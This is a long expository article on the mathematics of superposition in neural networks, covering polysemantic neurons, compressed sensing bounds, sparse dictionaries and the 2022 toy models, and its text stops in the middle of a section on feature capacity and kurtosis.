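# Mathematical models of computation in superposition and their use in interpretability research

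## Features, neurons and what superposition means

In artificial neural networks, superposition means that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions in the space of its internal values. The idea matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned, because it offers one explanation of why the individual parts of a network are often hard to interpret. A network might also compute with these overlapping properties, so that a layer carries out more operations than it has parts. Researchers call this computation in superposition. Theorems now describe how it could work, but it is an open question how far they have guided interpretability research on real networks.

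### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns its input, such as a passage of text, into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The theory mostly uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights automatically, so a network's builders do not know in advance what its internal numbers will represent.

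A layer of width d produces d numbers for each input, called its activations. These form a vector in a d-dimensional space, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call activation space in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They call every coordinate of this space a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic study of very small networks, use the word only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, typically because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

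The narrower usage helps with transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer contains MLP layers, which are made of neurons in this sense, and each layer adds its results to a shared vector called the residual stream. If one rotated the residual stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would be unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore not special, so it has dimensions but no neurons. Many recent transformers use a smoother function than ReLU. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, study a model that uses one called SiLU, and take a neuron's activation to be the value after SiLU is applied.

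A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and F is the number of features. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature, but Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network might discover and people have not. The third, which they prefer, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. Mathematical work mostly avoids the problem by taking the list of features as given.

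It usually assumes as well that each feature has a direction. If feature i has value fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activations are the sum

a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_F w_F.

This is the linear representation hypothesis. Some evidence for it comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis requires activations to be weighted sums of feature values, but the feature values can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways.

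To get a feature's value back, one can take another weighted sum, this time of the activations, with a constant added if needed. That sum is a read-off. When all the directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, using wᵢ itself as the weights returns fᵢ exactly. But a d-dimensional space has room for only d perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and the read-off becomes

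wᵢ · a = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ.

Everything after fᵢ is interference, the error that other active features cause.

Sparsity keeps interference tolerable. A feature is active when its value is not zero, and s is the largest number of features active on any one input. "Sparse" means that s is much smaller than F. Inactive features contribute nothing to the sum above, so at most s terms remain. Each term can be small because a high-dimensional space has a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. For example, if no two directions have a dot product above 0.05 in absolute value, and at most five features, each with a value of 0 or 1, are active together, the error never exceeds 0.25, no matter how many inactive features share the space.

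Without the limit on s, different inputs can become indistinguishable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, then maps to the same point as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If every colour may mix at most two of the three primaries, each point in the plane stands for only one colour, but salmon and white are no longer allowed.

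Interference can sometimes help a network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which words occur together in text. The networks gave words that often appear together directions that reinforce one another, so an active "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". Most of the theory, however, assumes that features are largely unrelated and treats interference as noise.

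### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through a case small enough to calculate by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, have to share a single number. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores their difference:

h = f₁ − f₂.

The two features point in opposite directions along one line. ReLU(h) estimates f₁, and ReLU(−h) estimates f₂. The last column of the table gives p + h/2, the linear estimate of f₁ (with a constant term) that has the smallest average squared error.

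| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p + ½ |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p − ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p |

The ReLUs are right in three rows out of four. They fail when both features are active, because the two contributions cancel and h looks just as it does when nothing is there. That happens with probability p², so each feature has an average squared error of p². Its variance, the amount by which it fluctuates in the first place, is p(1 − p). The share of the variance that the ReLU explains is therefore

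1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is about 89%, and at p = 0.01 about 99%. It approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

The linear estimate does not improve in this way as the features become rarer, because the signal and the noise shrink together. Both features contribute equally to the fluctuations of h, and a weighted sum cannot separate their contributions. The covariance of f₁ and h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation between f₁ and h is exactly ½ for every p, and half the variance of each feature stays unexplained.

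Is the sharing worth it? The alternative is to store f₁ alone and always guess the average for f₂, at a total squared error of p(1 − p). A linear read-off of the shared number has exactly the same total error, since each feature contributes half of p(1 − p), so without a nonlinearity the overlap has bought nothing. With the two ReLUs the total is 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.01 it is smaller by a factor of about fifty. (Shi and colleagues use a cruder alternative that always guesses zero for the dropped feature, and against that one sharing wins for any p below one half.)

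The same reasoning applies to features that can take any non-negative value. If only one feature is active, its ReLU returns its exact value. If both are active, with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 0.4, then h = 0.5 and the ReLUs return 0.5 and 0, so the larger value is reduced and the smaller one is lost.

To test whether a network represents something, researchers often fit a linear probe, which is a linear function of the network's activations, to labelled examples. A probe for f₁ would explain at most half the variance, even though a single ReLU recovers f₁ almost perfectly when the features are rare. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

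The example judges a read-off by its average error. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) require read-offs to be linear and to come within a fixed error ε of the true value on every permitted input. They chose this stricter standard because it suits reasoning about what a network can compute next. When the two features share one dimension, no weighted sum of h plus a constant gets ε below ¼, even if the features are never active together. Theorems can differ greatly on how many features fit into a layer without contradicting each other, because they may use average-case or worst-case standards and linear or nonlinear decoders. Many of the bounds come from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements.

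### Polysemantic neurons, crowded layers and shared computation

Discussions of superposition often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that neurons are polysemantic, that features outnumber dimensions, and that a network computes more functions than it has neurons.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. Superposition is a proposed explanation for this observed behavior. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

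The reverse inference fails, and a rotation is enough to show it. Take two features and two neurons, one feature per neuron, so that each neuron has a single clear meaning. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees. The neurons' activations become

n₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and n₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features, so someone who studied them one at a time would call them polysemantic, but this mixing comes entirely from the choice of axes. The two feature directions are still perpendicular, and there are no more features than dimensions. The features therefore don't interfere, and (n₁ + n₂)/√2 recovers f₁ exactly and (n₁ − n₂)/√2 recovers f₂, even when both are active.

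For this reason, Prieto and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Each feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all of them to a stated accuracy. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. Shi and colleagues, who adopt the definition, note that a set with fewer features than dimensions could satisfy it, so showing that features outnumber dimensions still requires counting them.

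Training can also produce polysemantic neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with one binary neuron and data with four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction thus favours the mixed neuron, although neither feature can be recovered from its output. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. Its neurons come to track combinations like x + y and x − y. They look mixed to anyone expecting separate neurons for x and y, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

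Researchers disagree about how many neurons are truly polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues point out that the label depends on what counts as a single concept. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the cat-and-car neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) accept that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

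The claim that networks compute in superposition is stronger than the claim that they store features in superposition. In the one-dimensional example, two features shared a single number, but reading them back took two ReLUs, one for each feature, so only the storage was compressed. A whole network could work like this, with a residual stream that holds more features than it has dimensions and neurons that each compute a single feature.

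Computation in superposition requires a layer to produce more new features than it has neurons. The standard test case is the logical AND of two features, which is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. One ReLU neuron can compute it, since for values of 0 and 1

ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) = f₁ AND f₂.

Hänni and colleagues call the task of computing the AND of every pair among F features universal AND. Using one neuron per pair takes F(F − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features. A layer computes in superposition if it does this with fewer neurons, with every answer still readable to within an error of ε. Its outputs must also be in superposition, because they outnumber the neurons that carry them. Being able to store features in superposition does not establish whether such a layer is possible.

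### Sparse dictionaries

If features do not line up with neurons, someone who wants to interpret a trained network has to find the feature directions first. One way to try is to learn a sparse dictionary, which is a set of directions, usually more than there are dimensions, chosen so that any given activation is a sum of only a few of them. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active dictionary entries, called latents. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 entries for a layer of 512 neurons. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one understandable feature, but low reconstruction error does not guarantee that, since quite different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well.

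### Three tests of whether theory led

Researchers who build dictionaries could in principle have developed their methods by trial and error, with theorems explaining only later why those methods worked. Three tests help to distinguish this case from one in which the theorems guided the methods.

A theoretical result counts as having led practical work only if it was public before the finding or method that people credit to it. Practitioners must also give the result as their reason for a choice, such as how many latents to use or which part of a network to decompose. A passing citation in an introduction is not enough, because people also cite work that didn't change what they did.

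In the most demanding test, the theory must predict a measurable property of networks that could have turned out otherwise, and the measurement must agree. Fitting a calculation to known data does not meet this test, and neither does proving a theorem. The limit of one half in the example above holds for any two independent features with equal variance that share one dimension in that way, regardless of how language models work. It would become a prediction about a language model if someone first identified two such features that the model stores as an opposed pair, and then measured how well linear read-offs recover them.

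## Compressed sensing, sparse coding and polysemantic neurons before 2022

Sparse dictionaries come from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a method called sparse coding, training a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from only a few dictionary entries per patch. Many of the entries the model learned were Gabor functions, short stretches of stripes with a particular position, angle and width. Neurons in the first visual area of mammals' brains respond to similar patterns. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, include natural sounds and works of art among the data on which sparse coding later succeeded.

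Sparse coding is the problem of finding a dictionary and the coefficients on its entries at the same time. Compressed sensing, which followed about ten years later, is an easier problem because the dictionary is already known.

### Recovering a sparse vector

Recovering the feature values f₁, …, f_F from a d-dimensional activation vector a and the F known feature directions means solving d equations in F unknowns. When F > d, there are infinitely many solutions, but at most one is s-sparse (has at most s nonzero entries) if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent. If two different s-sparse vectors produced the same a, their difference would have at most 2s nonzero entries and would produce zero, which contradicts linear independence. Random directions almost always meet this condition when d ≥ 2s.

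So in principle, 20 numbers determine which 10 of a million features are active, and their values. But an exhaustive search would have to check about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten features, and a tiny error in the 20 numbers could lead to a completely different answer.

Basis pursuit avoids the search. Among all vectors f that reproduce a, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, |f₁| + … + |f_F|, which standard linear programming methods can find efficiently. For example, take three directions in a plane, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let only the third feature be active, with value 1. Then a = (0.6, 0.8), and every solution has the form

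f = (0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t), t).

The sum of absolute values is |t| + 1.4|1 − t|, which is smallest at the true answer, t = 1. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives t = ½ and the vector (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), with all three features active.

Basis pursuit works only for some sets of directions. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) introduced a condition that guarantees it works, the restricted isometry property. They define δₛ as the smallest number for which any weighted sum of at most s directions has a squared length between 1 − δₛ and 1 + δₛ times the sum of its squared weights. Perpendicular directions of length one have δₛ = 0. If δ₂ₛ is below 1, no two s-sparse vectors produce the same activations, and under a somewhat stricter condition basis pursuit recovers the original vector exactly. The full set of directions may therefore overlap heavily as long as every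 small group is close to perpendicular.

Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once d is about s·log(F/s), up to a constant factor. In *Introduction to Compressed Sensing*, Davenport, Duarte and colleagues trace forerunners of the idea to 1795, but they credit the field itself to Donoho and to Candes, Romberg and Tao, whose papers include *Robust Uncertainty Principles*. Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* (2006) also covers vectors that are only approximately sparse. Donoho stresses that one can fix the measurements in advance, without knowing which entries will matter, but that the reconstruction has to be nonlinear.

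The constants are a weak point. With half as many measurements as entries, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery only if at most 0.023% of the entries were nonzero. In their numerical experiments it worked up to about 17%. (The theorem covers every sparse vector, while experiments can only sample some.)

### The price of a linear read-off

A neuron in the next layer cannot run basis pursuit because it takes only one weighted sum of its inputs. How well a fixed weighted sum can recover a feature depends on how close to orthogonal the feature directions can be.

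Random directions also work well, with each coordinate set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss. The dot product of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so it is usually small. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that it exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). F directions form fewer than F²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs keeps every dot product between −μ and μ once d is above 4·ln(F)/μ². For a fixed μ, the number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with d. The more general Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 shows that any F points fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log F with the distances between them nearly unchanged.

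The Welch bound of 1974 limits this from the other side. As Shi and colleagues state it, among F directions of length one, at least one pair overlaps by

√((F − d)/(d(F − 1)))

or more, which is close to 1/√d when F is much larger than d. The root-mean-square overlap obeys the same bound. With a million features in 115 dimensions it comes to 0.093. If ten active features each overlap an inactive one by that much, with the same sign, reading along the inactive feature's own direction gives 0.93 when the true value is 0.

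The read-off can also use other weights. Garg and colleagues point out that the weights for one feature only have to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, and they construct a case in which all the feature directions are almost parallel and linear read-offs still work. Their lower bound holds for any choice of weights. The proof uses the F × F table of how strongly each read-off responds to each direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. If d is too small, some row has at least 2s off-diagonal entries larger than ε/s in absolute value. At least s of these entries have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly s of the features with same-sign entries pushes the error above ε.

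The table below gives rough widths for F = 1,000,000 and s = 10, using natural logarithms and setting all constants, including the dependence on ε, to one.

| Guarantee | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit recovers every s-sparse vector (sufficient) | s·log(F/s) | 115 |
| Linear read-offs work for every s-sparse vector (necessary) | (s²/log s)·log(F/s) | 500 |
| Linear read-offs work for every s-sparse vector (sufficient) | s²·log F | 1,380 |

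Requiring a linear read-off raises the number from 115 to 1,380, though the true requirement may be nearer 500. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each read-off does not help much, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. If an input without the feature gets a higher weighted sum than an input with it, no threshold can classify both correctly. The earlier example of two features in one dimension is consistent with this because it was judged by average error.

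These figures omit constants, so they are useful only for comparison. With the constants included and ε = ½, the random construction needs overlaps below 0.05 and about 22,100 dimensions, which still allows about 45 features per dimension.

Much of this cost comes from insisting on every combination of features, including very unlucky ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features, draws the directions at random, and asks for all read-offs to be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Without noise,

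d ≥ (2s/ε²)·ln(2F/δ)

is enough. For ε = ½ and a 1% chance of failure that is about 1,530 dimensions, and the growth in s is linear again. For a network that only has to do well on most inputs, this may be the more relevant figure.

Vompa notes that the same growth appears in the theory of hyperdimensional computing, also known as vector symbolic architectures. Researchers in that field had been computing with superposed vectors on purpose since the 1990s. In one common scheme each symbol gets a random vector of +1s and −1s. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry binds them into a pair, and adding vectors stores several pairs in one:

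v = COLOUR × RED + SHAPE × CIRCLE.

To look up the colour in v = COLOUR × RED + SHAPE × CIRCLE, one multiplies v by COLOUR again. Every entry of COLOUR squares to 1, so the result is RED plus COLOUR × SHAPE × CIRCLE. The second term is nearly perpendicular to all the known symbols and acts as noise, so comparing the result with each known symbol picks out RED. People design these operations by hand, and the scheme does not settle whether a layer of ReLU neurons can compute in superposition or whether training would find such a layer.

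### When the dictionary is unknown

Everything so far assumes that the directions are known. Someone studying a trained network has only the activations, and has to find both the directions and the values.

The activations leave the order and scale of the dictionary's directions undetermined, since renumbering the features, or doubling a direction and halving its feature's value, changes nothing in the activations. Hillar and Sommer asked when these are the only ambiguities, a property known as identifiability. They assume that no two s-sparse vectors give the same activations, and that the data include enough varied examples of every possible set of s active features. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all the data exactly, using at most s entries per example, must match the original up to order and scale, regardless of the algorithm that found it.

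The number of examples known to be sufficient can be very large, however. With randomly drawn values, s + 1 examples for each possible set of s features suffice, which comes to 14,850 examples for a hundred features active two at a time and about 3 × 10⁵⁴ for a million features active ten at a time. Far fewer may be enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that on the order of d·log d examples are enough under a random model, and it also gives an efficient algorithm. Both results are limited to dictionaries with no more entries than dimensions, which excludes superposition.

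Both results also assume that the dictionary reconstructs the data exactly. With real activations the reconstruction is only approximate, so the theorems no longer rule out other dictionaries. It might therefore be impossible to identify the feature directions from the activations alone, even if someone who knew the directions could read the feature values perfectly.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment that resembles the later work on superposition. The experimenters randomly mixed the pixels of 16 by 16 image patches into half as many numbers, then ran sparse coding on the mixtures. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but when they correlated the learned values with the original patches, the familiar Gabor functions reappeared. The experiment was motivated by the idea from neuroscience that a brain area receiving signals through a narrow bundle of fibres might recover the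 sender's sparse code in this way.

### Dictionaries for words and for a transformer

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied sparse coding to word meanings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. A word vector is one list of numbers that represents a word in every context, so the vector for "tie" has to cover clothing, drawn matches and knots. They argued that such a vector is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have on their own, and called this linear superposition.

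The group based this claim on a theory that models text as the output of a topic that drifts slowly from sentence to sentence. From it they derived that each sense's weight in the sum should be proportional to how often that sense occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained the vectors, and compared them with the predicted sums. For GloVe vectors, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with ten merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000, when the merged words made up about 90% of the vocabulary. The prediction could have failed this test, although the group had adjusted an earlier version of the model to fit what they had seen of ambiguous words.

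To find the senses without labels, they fitted a dictionary of about 2,000 entries to 300-dimensional word vectors, representing each word with at most five entries. For "tie", the method returned entries near "trousers", "league", "goalless", "cables" and, mistakenly, "soprano". In a test where it had to pick a word's true senses out of a list of twenty, it performed about as well as non-native speakers of English.

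By the rough formulas above, 300 dimensions are more than enough for 2,000 directions used five at a time, since basis pursuit would need about 30 and linear read-offs about 190. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee of identifiability, however, would require more than 10¹⁵ word vectors, and the vocabulary had fewer than 70,000 words. Arora and colleagues instead fitted the dictionary several times from different random starts and found that a large fraction of the entries recurred. They used such reruns to choose the dictionary's size.

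Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended dictionary learning from fixed word vectors to the activations of a transformer. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of the language model BERT. They had found the individual dimensions uninterpretable, but many dictionary entries had a recognisable meaning. One responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". It did not separate this sense from the others at the input, but did so almost completely by the fourth layer. A classifier using only this entry's value reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. Other entries responded to strings of adjectives, or to measurements with a conversion in brackets.

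The score covers one word and one dictionary entry, and the researchers chose that entry because its strongest examples already showed the pattern. Still, the result shows that a sparse dictionary could extract an interpretable direction from a transformer in March 2021, before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models.

### Cars among the dog detectors

The puzzle about neurons arose separately, in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found many that they could explain. One exception responded to both cats and cars. Images optimised to excite it contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it did not seem to be detecting a subtle property shared by both. Such neurons were a practical obstacle to interpretation because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings,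 their single connection stands for 25 possible relations.

Olah and colleagues based their proposed explanation on a different part of the network. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this mixing of a clean feature with others superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They also noted that high-dimensional spaces contain many nearly perpendicular directions.

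The proposal already contains sparsity and near-orthogonality, the two main ingredients of the later theory, but it is based on one worked example. Olah and colleagues did not count features, calculate how many a layer could hold, or show that saving neurons was the reason for the mixing. As remedies, they suggested "unfolding" a network into pure features or training networks without polysemantic neurons.

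When the toy models appeared in September 2022, polysemantic neurons had been a recognised problem for more than two years, and researchers had been using sparse dictionaries on a transformer for a year and a half. The compressed sensing bounds were older, but they do not seem to have prompted either development. Yun and colleagues justified their dictionary by the results on word vectors and by the way a transformer's layers add to a shared stream. The nearly matching bounds for linear read-offs, which are closer to what a network layer does, came in 2026.

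## The 2022 toy models of superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so they can't be counted to check whether they outnumber the model's dimensions. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on features they had made up. They knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown superposition of features in a neural network.

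### Storing features and reading them back

The input is a list of F numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network compresses the list x into d numbers, where d is smaller than F, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Because the second step reuses W, the network reads each feature along its own direction, adds a constant bᵢ and applies a ReLU. Compressed sensing had some influence on this design. Elhage and colleagues say they reused W partly because they expected its columns to be almost perpendicular in Candes and Tao's sense.

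Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was active with probability p = 0.2, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

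The loss on inputs with a single active feature of value 1 explains the difference:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second is the error from interference. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign would add to this error. The ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature overlaps its two neighbours by 0.31 and the other two by −0.81, so only the neighbours cause errors. A bias of −0.31 would remove those errors, but it would lower the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69 unless the vectors became longer. Inputs with several active features add further errors, but such inputs become uncommon as p falls.

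### When sharing pays

Elhage and colleagues mapped the conditions for superposition using two features in one dimension. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. The network can keep only the first, only the second, or store both as x₁ − x₂, as in the earlier example.

The boundary between these options takes only a few lines to work out. Suppose I is at most 1. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the difference, each output is wrong only when both features are active, by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing therefore wins when

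p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

For equally important features this means p below 0.57, and for I = 0.1, p below 0.16. If the second feature is more important, the same formula applies with 1/I in place of I.

At the boundary, the best weights jump from one arrangement to another, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They trained ten networks for each combination of I and p, and the resulting map resembled the calculated one. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind let the two weights take any value and solved the case without biases. He found that some of the transitions were then gradual. He also found another solution for common, important features, in which both point the same way and the network stores something like their sum. Several other outside researchers reproduced the basic results.

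### Pentagons and pairs

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed surprisingly regular shapes. To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a direction perpendicular to all others scores 1, and one that the network has dropped scores 0. In between, the scores clustered at a few fractions.

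| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The groups occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its group. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the best arrangement over a wide range of p. The network may leave out some features even when all are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later analysis of the same model, distinguishes this partial representation from full representation.

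Correlations between features changed the shapes. Features that tend to occur together were perpendicular if there was room, and side by side if there was not. With still less room, the network merged them into one direction. Features that never occur together tended to be opposite each other. Elhage and colleagues suspected that much of this geometry was specific to the toy model.

### A limit from compressed sensing

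An appendix to the paper argues that the number of features cannot grow exponentially with d if each feature is active with a fixed probability, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions can. If the network reconstructs every s-sparse input accurately enough and W has the restricted isometry property, one can turn the network into a compressed sensing algorithm by keeping its s largest outputs and adjusting their values until they reproduce h. Such algorithms are known to need d to be at least about s·log(F/s).

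About pF features are active on a typical input, so s grows along with F. Substituting s = pF gives

d ≥ c · F · p · log(1/p)

for some constant c. The number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to d. If c were 1, there could be at most about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001 (using natural logarithms). The exponential counts assume instead that the number of active features stays fixed while F grows.

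The toy network probably stays well below this upper bound, since it recovers each feature with only a weighted sum and a ReLU. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to many of the trained networks, because a dropped feature has a direction of length close to zero, which violates the restricted isometry property.

### Forty neurons and a hundred absolute values

So far the network only stored features. Elhage and colleagues then trained one to compute with them, choosing the absolute value as the task because two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly:

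|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

They let active features take values between −1 and 1, and used separate weights for the two layers:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

The target for each output yᵢ is |xᵢ|. With three features and six neurons, training found the expected solution, in which each feature has one neuron for its positive side and one for its negative side.

The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, and each feature was a fifth less important than the one before. When the probability p that a feature was active was 0.3 or above, every neuron responded to a single feature. At p = 0.03, a few neurons responded to many unimportant features, while most of the others still responded to only one. At p = 0.001, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. This was the first example of a trained network computing with neurons shared between features.

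To see how sharing worked, Elhage and colleagues examined one network with only a little superposition. Some of its neurons served two features with unequal weights. Their example of such weights corresponds to

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂),

which feeds into y₁ with weight ½ and into y₂ with weight 2. When x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, h₁ is ½. It adds the correct 1 to y₂ and a mere ¼ to y₁. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, h₁ is 2. It adds the correct 1 to y₁, but also 4 to y₂, which should be zero.

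A second neuron removes this error. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁) and feeds into y₂ with weight −5. For x₁ = 1, the sum at y₂ is 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU changes to 0. For x₂ = −1 alone, the second neuron outputs 0, so y₂ is still correct. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 together, h₁ is 2.5 and the sum at y₂ is 5 − 5 = 0, although the answer should be 1. The inhibition cancels the real signal along with the interference, but this matters little as long as the two features rarely occur together.

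*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) retrained a smaller version with six inputs. It was hard to train, so the researchers kept the best of 1,000 random starts. The error grew steadily with the number of active features, as expected from this mechanism.

The experiment does not establish how much the network gained by sharing neurons between features. Without sharing, 40 neurons could handle the 20 most important features, which carry about 99% of the total importance. Elhage and colleagues could not use the loss to measure the benefit of sharing, because changing p changes the task. Each output also depended on only one input, so the network never had to combine features as a logical AND does. The inputs were 100 separate numbers, whereas a layer inside a real network might receive features that already interfere with each other.

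Elhage and colleagues asked whether their absolute value example was typical of computation in superposition or a special case. Proofs about a more general task followed in 2024, and more trained examples followed in 2025 and 2026.

### Capacity and the kurtosis threshold

In October 2022, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues explained the phase diagram in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* as the best way to allocate limited capacity among features. They call Dᵢ the capacity of a feature and write it Cᵢ. Each feature's capacity is at most 1, and the total is at most d. To reach the lowest possible loss, capacity must therefore go to whichever feature reduces the loss most per unit. Features get a fraction of a dimension only if extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for all of them.

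To make this exact, the group from Redwood Research chose a task that they could solve on paper. The target is one number, the weighted sum of squares

y = v₁x₁² + … + v_F x_F²,

in which the weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of the d neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results and a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their kurtosis k is the average of x⁴. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

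The benefit of a little more capacity for feature i works out as

2 · [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

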